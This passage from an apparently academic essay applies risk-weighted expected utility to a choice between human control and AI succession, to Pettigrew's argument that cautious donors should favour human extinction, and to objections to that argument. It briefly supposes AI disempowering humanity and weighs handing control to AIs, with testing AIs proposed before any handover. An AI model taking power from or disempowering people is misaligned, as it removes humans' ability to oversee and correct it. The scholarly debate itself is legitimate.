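Estimates of suffering also need to cover human control, not only AI rule. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* expected companies to produce most digital minds in the first decade, with a median share of 65%. Their reasons for fearing that those minds would suffer included neglect by developers, treatment as tools by users, and a lack of legal protection, all of which could happen while humans remain in charge. At $k=3$, human control loses its lead if its chance of ending in a suffering world rises from 2% to about 3.2%, even if succession's chance stays at 5%.

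## When the rule prefers an empty world to either option

Every flip point so far is between human control and succession. We can also compare each option with a guaranteed empty world, which has value 0. This shows whether the option is worth its risks or is only the better of two bad gambles. Few people want an empty world, however, and it isn't clear that anyone could guarantee one.

In the running model, succession falls below the empty world once $k$ exceeds about 2.87. Human control does so at about 3.47.

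| k | Human control | Succession | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 15.3 | Succession, human control, empty |
| 2.75 | 2.7 | 1.7 | Human control, succession, empty |
| 3 | 1.7 | −1.8 | Human control, empty, succession |
| 4 | −1.6 | −12.3 | Empty, human control, succession |

People with $k=3$ and $k=4$ both rank human control above succession, but the person with $k=4$ would prefer a guaranteed empty world to either. Anyone who opposes AI succession because they are very risk-averse should check whether the same risk aversion also makes them prefer an empty world to human control.

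An option's REU falls towards the value of its worst outcome as $k$ grows, so any option with some chance of a suffering world eventually drops below 0. If suffering worlds were impossible, neither option would drop below 0, because no outcome would be worse than an empty world.

A person who thinks suffering worlds are worse than −100 can prefer the empty world to both options without being extremely cautious. At $k=2$, succession ranks below the empty world if the suffering world is worse than −256, and human control does too if it is worse than −286. If the suffering world is worth −500, even a person with $k=1.5$ values succession at −1.7 and human control at only 1.4.

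The shape of the risk function matters even more. The bottom-heavy function with $a=1/3$ implies no more caution on a coin flip than the power function with $k=2.28$. Yet both options rank above the empty world under the power function and well below it under the bottom-heavy one. A person whose everyday caution looks ordinary could therefore prefer an empty world to either option.

### Pettigrew's argument

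The best-known argument of this kind is Pettigrew's, which concerns human extinction. It challenges longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future for humanity and improving the lives in it. Pettigrew assumes that longtermists are right about what is valuable and changes only the rule for choosing under uncertainty.

A donor can keep their money, which leaves the status quo in place, or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to prevent extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity.

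| Future | Utility | Probability in the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Mediocre | 10¹¹ | About 0.99 |
| Extinct within a century | 10⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |

The unit is a year of extraordinarily happy human life, so $10^{19}$ stands for ten billion people over a billion years and $10^{11}$ for ten billion people over a decade. Extinction within a century has a value slightly above 0 because it still leaves a hundred years of ordinary life. The miserable future's value is the negative of the happy one's, on the assumption that pain can be as bad as pleasure is good.

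Pettigrew follows longtermists in assuming that the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one. They point to how much human lives have improved over the past thousand years.

A gift to the Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and a gift to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion. Lowering the chance of extinction therefore makes the miserable future slightly more likely, along with the happy one.

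On expected utility, the Happy Future Fund ranks first by a wide margin. The gift adds about a billion units, while saving a hundred young children with the same money would add about 7,000 years of life. At $k=1.5$ the order reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first, the status quo second and the Happy Future Fund last.

To turn this into a moral conclusion, Pettigrew assumes that REU is the correct theory of choice and that it governs moral choices as well as self-interested ones. He also assumes that the utilities come from morality, while the probabilities and the attitude to risk come from the person choosing. It follows that a moderately cautious donor ought to support the Quiet End Foundation. A more ambitious version of the argument replaces the donor's attitude to risk with a combination of the attitudes of everyone affected, so it applies to bold donors too.

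### Where the preference flips

The flip point on these numbers is easy to find. Let $U=10^{19}$ be the size of the two extreme utilities and $m=10^{11}$ the value of the mediocre future. Let $p$, $s$ and $e$ be the probabilities of the happy future, the miserable future and extinction. Extinction's own utility is so small beside the others that we can treat it as 0. Then

$$REU\approx -U\big[1-(1-s)^k\big]+m(1-e-s)^k+Up^k$$

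A gift to the Happy Future Fund multiplies $p$, $s$ and $1-e-s$ by $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is about $10^{-5}$. For such a small change $(1+\varepsilon)^k$ is close to $1+k\varepsilon$, and because $s$ is tiny, $1-(1-s)^k$ is close to $ks$. The gift therefore changes REU by about

$$k\varepsilon\,\big[\,Up^k+m\,(0.99)^k-Us\,\big]$$

The preference flips when the bracket is zero:

$$10^{19-5k}+10^{11}\times0.99^k=10^{12}$$

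The solution is $k\approx1.41$. Without the mediocre future it would be exactly 1.4, the ratio of the exponents in $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$.

The flip comes from the change in $Up^k$, the contribution of the happy future. The extra weight on the miserable future is the $k$ outside the bracket, which multiplies the gains as well as the loss. Inside the bracket, the loss $Us$ does not depend on $k$.

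| Effect of the gift, in millions of units | k = 1 | Tie (k ≈ 1.41) | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy future more likely | +1,010 | +12.8 | +4.8 |
| Extinction less likely | +1.0 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Miserable future more likely | −10.1 | −14.2 | −15.2 |
| **Total** | **+1,001** | **0** | **−8.9** |

Between $k=1$ and the tie, the loss from the miserable future grows by two-fifths, while the gain from the happy one shrinks to about an eightieth. At $k=1.5$ the gift would lower REU even if the miserable future counted for no more than it does at $k=1$, since $4.8+1.5-10.1$ is negative. Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* summarises the argument by calling extinction the less risky option. That is right, but with a power function the donor chooses extinction mostly because they give almost no weight to a one-in-100,000 chance of something wonderful.

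A bottom-heavy risk function with $a\approx0.63$ gives a coin flip the same value as $k=1.5$ does, and it also favours the Quiet End Foundation, but here the reason is that the miserable future gets almost 400 times its probability in weight. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, if we extend it to such tiny probabilities, gives the happy future about ten times as much weight as the miserable one, so it favours the Happy Future Fund.

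Just below the flip point, at $k=1.4$, the donor still ranks the Happy Future Fund above the status quo and the status quo above the Quiet End Foundation. But they already rank certain extinction above all three, because the status quo is worth about $-3\times10^{11}$. They think ending humanity for certain would be an improvement, but making its end slightly more likely would do harm. We therefore can't infer from how someone ranks an empty world whether they want extinction to become more likely.

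### How robust the result is

Pettigrew varies several of the inputs. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six, and forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of extinction at one in fifty when Pettigrew wrote. The Quiet End Foundation still wins at $k=1.5$ and above with either figure, and with every other probability of extinction. The result is also the same whether the gift shifts that probability by one in ten million or one in a hundred, because a larger shift multiplies the gains and losses in the formula by about the same amount.

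The result is less stable when the charities also improve the future. Suppose both spend part of the money making the happy future about twice as likely and dividing the chance of the miserable one by $n$. At $k=1.5$, the Happy Future Fund overtakes its rival almost as soon as $n$ exceeds 1. At $k=1.7$, it does so only when $n$ reaches nearly 5, and at $k=2$ it still hasn't when $n$ is 9. Pettigrew acknowledges that the ranking becomes very sensitive to risk aversion in this test.

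None of these tests lowers only the chance of the miserable future. If that chance is one in 100 million instead of one in 10 million, the flip point rises from 1.41 to about 1.9. If it is one in a billion, $k$ would have to exceed 200. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart with any confidence, so the argument depends heavily on a number that is close to a guess.

The value of the mediocre future matters just as much. If it equalled seventy years instead of ten of extraordinary happiness for ten billion people, the Happy Future Fund would win at $k=1.5$. With 110 years, it would win for every $k$ up to about 9. Seventy years is still tiny compared with a billion, but the mediocre future has a probability of 0.99, and a cautious person gives almost full weight to a nearly certain improvement. As with human control in the running model, the value of an ordinary, likely future affects the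 verdict far more than its small size suggests.

### Whether to blame the rule

Many people will take the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is false. Pettigrew expects them to blame longtermists' theory of value or their consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on the goodness of its results. Pettigrew is unsure what we should conclude overall: "I confess, I don't know". Pettigrew hopes that readers will think harder about how risk should figure in moral decisions, rather than redirect their donations or give up effective altruism.

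The fault may also lie in REU itself. Much of its appeal comes from cases like Sheila's, where caution looks sensible. If we trust the rule because it matches our judgments about birdwatching, we should trust it less when it recommends ending humanity because of a one-in-ten-million danger. But expected utility theory also gives verdicts that are hard to accept on the same numbers. It values the Happy Future Fund's small reduction in risk at a billion years of life, so it ranks a gift to the fund above saving the lives of fourteen million young children for certain.

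Pettigrew had argued earlier that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2015) defends REU against that argument and a related one by Rachael Briggs. So a person can find the extinction argument valid and still reject its use of REU.

Another objection is that REU, applied to total welfare, can favour one policy when everyone affected prefers another. Pettigrew describes a choice between two policies. Under the first, Ann gets 12 if a coin lands heads and −8 if it lands tails, while Bob gets 0. Under the second, Bob faces the same coin flip and Ann gets 1. Ann maximises expected utility, so she values the flip at 2 and prefers it to 1. Bob has $k=1.4$, so he values the flip at −0.42 and prefers 0. Both therefore prefer the first policy, but REU favours the second because its total is higher by 1 however the coin lands. Pettigrew answers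 that expected utility theory would favour it too, since any plausible rule ranks an option higher if it is certain to produce a higher total.

### Adding value to the human future

Longtermists could instead reject the utilities assigned to these futures. Besides pleasure, a long happy future would contain art, science and philosophy, which may have value of their own. A miserable future would lack these higher goods, but their absence wouldn't make it any worse than its pain already does. Counting them would therefore raise the utility of the best future without lowering that of the worst.

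Pettigrew replies that higher goods would have to raise the happy future's value a great deal. At $k=1.5$ the Quiet End Foundation wins unless they multiply that value by more than about 2.5, and at $k=1.6$ it wins even if they multiply it by 8. The tie condition gives slightly higher limits, 2.9 and 9. Each further increase of 0.1 in $k$ roughly triples the limit, which reaches about 900 at $k=2$.

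A different proposal is that it is good for humanity, or for intelligent beings in general, to exist at all. That would add value to the miserable future as well. Pettigrew doubts the proposal because we value people for their potential to create, love and make each other happy, and nobody in the miserable future fulfils that potential. If human cruelty caused the misery, that future might be even worse.

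This answer leaves out the mediocre future. Suppose humanity's continued existence is worth $6\times10^{11}$ units in the happy and mediocre futures and nothing in the miserable one. The Happy Future Fund then wins at $k=1.5$, and nearly all of the change comes from the mediocre future, where people do fulfil some of their potential. This added value is less than a ten-millionth of the happy future's value. A longtermist who thinks survival has even this much value of its own can accept $k=1.5$ and still want to prevent extinction.

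Pettigrew has a similar reply to appeals to what people want. Most of us want humanity to go on, and past generations made sacrifices on the understanding that it would. But Pettigrew thinks that we want it to go on in a good way, and that our ancestors did too. Satisfying that wish makes the happy future better, and frustrating it makes the miserable one worse.

Counting animals and AIs doesn't restore the case for the Happy Future Fund either. More minds would enjoy the good future, but more would also suffer in the bad one, and multiplying every utility by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. Pettigrew adds that factory farming has made the lives of livestock much worse while human lives improved, and that AIs could fare as badly as the animals. A human future might therefore be a suffering world even if humans do well in it.

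### Reducing misery instead

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even someone cautious enough to prioritize avoiding misery should not choose extinction. Such a person can instead work against possible causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. For any given reduction in the chance of a miserable future, it is better to shift that probability to a happy or mediocre future than to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk, because both futures are better than extinction.

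In the running model, a person with $k=4$ ranks the empty world above human control, but a small change might be enough to remove that preference. They would be indifferent between the two if the chance of a suffering world under human control fell from 2% to 1.6% and the difference went to modest futures. For them to be indifferent between succession and the empty world, succession's chance of a suffering world would have to fall from 5% to 1.6%, with the difference going to an empty world.

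One might object that threats of this kind are hard to remove for good, so only extinction would end them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that peaceful extinction is not realistic. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement concedes that the movement could succeed only if everyone complied. Attempts that didn't depend on consent would involve things like war, environmental ruin or dangerous AI, and each of these could leave survivors in a much worse world. For example, AI might disempower humanity without killing it. Trying to cause extinction could therefore raise the chance of the outcome a cautious person fears most.

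This is a strong objection to acting on the argument, and Pettigrew's test with $n$ doesn't fully answer it. In that test both charities improve the future by the same amount, while Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have in mind a charity that spends everything on preventing misery. But their objection doesn't change the ranking. A person with $k=1.5$ who accepts Pettigrew's numbers still thinks a peaceful end would be better than the status quo, even if nobody can bring one about.

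### Two planets

Even a person who ranks an empty world first seems to have a reason to wait, because a surviving humanity might learn more or gain the power to prevent disasters elsewhere. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that REU can undermine this reason too.

In their example there are two inhabited planets, ours and a nearby one. There is a 70% chance that civilisation becomes a utopia on both, worth 100 per planet, and a 30% chance that it becomes a dystopia on both, worth −100 per planet. An extinct planet is worth 0. At $k=2$, letting civilisation continue on one planet is worth

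$$-100+200\times0.7^2=-2$$

so extinction is slightly better. Humanity can end itself now, or wait to see whether it can develop the technology to reach the other planet and end civilisation there too. The technology has an even chance of working. If humanity waits, it will end itself later whatever happens.

If humanity acts now, the other planet's gamble goes ahead, and the result is worth −2. If it waits, there is a 50% chance that both planets end up extinct, a 15% chance that the other planet becomes a dystopia and a 35% chance that it becomes a utopia:

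$$-100+100\times0.85^2+100\times0.35^2=-15.5$$

Waiting is much worse, even though it only adds a chance to stop a gamble the person would like to stop. Ending both planets for certain would be worth 0 and saving both would be worth −4, so waiting ranks below every other possibility in the example.

The new middle outcome causes this. Waiting halves the probabilities of a utopia and a dystopia, but it cuts the utopia's weight to a quarter, from 0.49 to 0.1225, while the dystopia's weight falls only from 0.51 to 0.2775. The change in the utopia's weight lowers the value of waiting by 36.75 points and the change in the dystopia's weight raises it by 23.25, so waiting is worth 13.5 points less than acting now. This violates Betweenness again, because a coin flip between something worth 0 and something worth −2 comes out worse than either.

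The result holds only for moderate caution, with $k$ between about 1.94 and 3.3. Below that range, a person thinks the gamble is worth taking and so doesn't want to stop it. Above it, waiting is better again, because a sufficiently cautious person gives more weight to the lower chance of a dystopia than to any change in the chance of a utopia. At $k=4$, for example, waiting is worth −46 and not waiting is worth −52.

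Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that wanting to avoid great suffering is different from wanting to avoid great risks. Someone who cared about suffering itself would have a reason to wait and help the other planet. They leave open whether the example justifies abandoning REU.

### Free information

A related problem arises when waiting brings only knowledge. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who maximises expected utility never loses, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before choosing. If $E$ stands for what the evidence might turn out to be and $A$ for the available acts, then

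$$\sum_E P(E)\,\max_A EU(A\mid E)\ \ge\ \max_A\sum_E P(E)\,EU(A\mid E)$$

The left side is the value of looking first and then picking the best act for what one finds, and the right side is the value of picking a single act in advance. The left side can't be smaller, because a person who looks can still pick the act they would have picked in advance. The proof relies on a plan's expected utility being the average of its branches' expected utilities, which isn't true of REU.

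Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use a version of the Allais choices in which someone holds one of a hundred lottery tickets and must choose between two prize schemes.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe scheme | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky scheme | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

At $k=2$, with utility equal to money, the safe scheme is worth 1,000 and the risky one about 990. Now suppose the person can find out for free whether their ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, the choice makes no difference. If it is, the risky scheme is worth $2{,}000\times(10/11)^2\approx1{,}653$, so they will switch to it. Looking therefore has the same results as taking the risky scheme from the start. They prefer the safe scheme, so they refuse to look.

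Buchak's explanation is that true evidence can mislead. If the person holds ticket 1, learning that it is among the first eleven leads them to give up \$1,000 and win nothing. For an expected-utility maximiser, the chance that evidence helps always makes up for the chance that it misleads, but a cautious person may weigh them differently. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that this explanation doesn't apply to the case of the two planets, because the new technology can't mislead anyone.

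Buchak also suggested that refusing evidence might serve a person's goals and still be bad inquiry. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this distinction isn't enough to defend a duty to gather evidence. If a person may be risk-averse in pursuing their goals, they may also be risk-averse in pursuing accurate beliefs, so even someone who cares only about accuracy can have reason to avoid evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow don't decide whether this counts against risk aversion or against the duty.

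All these results assume *sophisticated choice*, in which a person predicts what they will later prefer and plans around it. The alternative is *resolute choice*, in which a person adopts the best overall plan and sticks to it even if they later prefer a different option. A resolute ticket-holder can look, keep the safe scheme and lose nothing. Resolute choice also removes the penalty for waiting in the two-planet example, but only if humanity commits to leaving the other planet alone even when it can stop the gamble there.

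Choices that unfold over time cause problems for REU more generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes inconsistency over time as the most widely discussed worry about theories of this kind.

### Postponing succession

Postponing AI succession looks attractive because humans can hand over control later but probably can't take it back. For a cautious person, the value of this flexibility depends on what the delay would bring.

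Under REU, a delay that brings only uncertainty about who will be in control can be worse than choosing either option now. At $k\approx2.65$, both options in the running model are worth about 3.2. If politics will settle the matter after the delay, with even odds of either option and nobody having learned anything, the delay is worth only 0.3.

Information can also make a delay look bad. In an earlier example, a person with $k=2$ preferred a certain modest future, valued at 10, to a gamble on flourishing, valued at 9. Once both options shared a 20% chance of flourishing, the same person preferred the gamble, now valued at 19.4, to the modest future, now valued at 13.6. If human control offers the modest future and succession offers the gamble, this person prefers succession as long as both share that chance.

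Suppose they could wait, without losing anything by the delay, and find out whether that shared flourishing will arrive. If it will, the choice doesn't matter, and if it won't, they are back to comparing 10 with 9 and will keep human control. Waiting therefore leads to the plan worth 13.6, so a person who foresees this would rather hand over control at once than learn something that would change their mind. An expected-utility maximiser would choose succession either way and would have no reason to avoid the information.

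A resolute person could wait and then hand over control regardless of what they learned in the meantime. This is hard even for one person, and a delay in AI succession might last for generations. People who had never agreed to the plan would then have to carry out an irreversible handover that they thought was a mistake.

But cautious people still have a reason to wait, mainly because a delay lets humans test the AI, and a good test changes the odds. Suppose $k=3$, so that succession is worth −1.8 and human control 1.7. A perfect test would identify every AI that would create a suffering world, and humans would keep control if the AI failed. If the result is independent of how well humans would govern themselves, waiting for it is worth 13.2.

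A test that caught only half of the dangerous AIs, and never rejected a safe one, would give waiting a value of 5.6. Waiting would then be better than human control without the test as long as the delay added less than about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of a suffering world.
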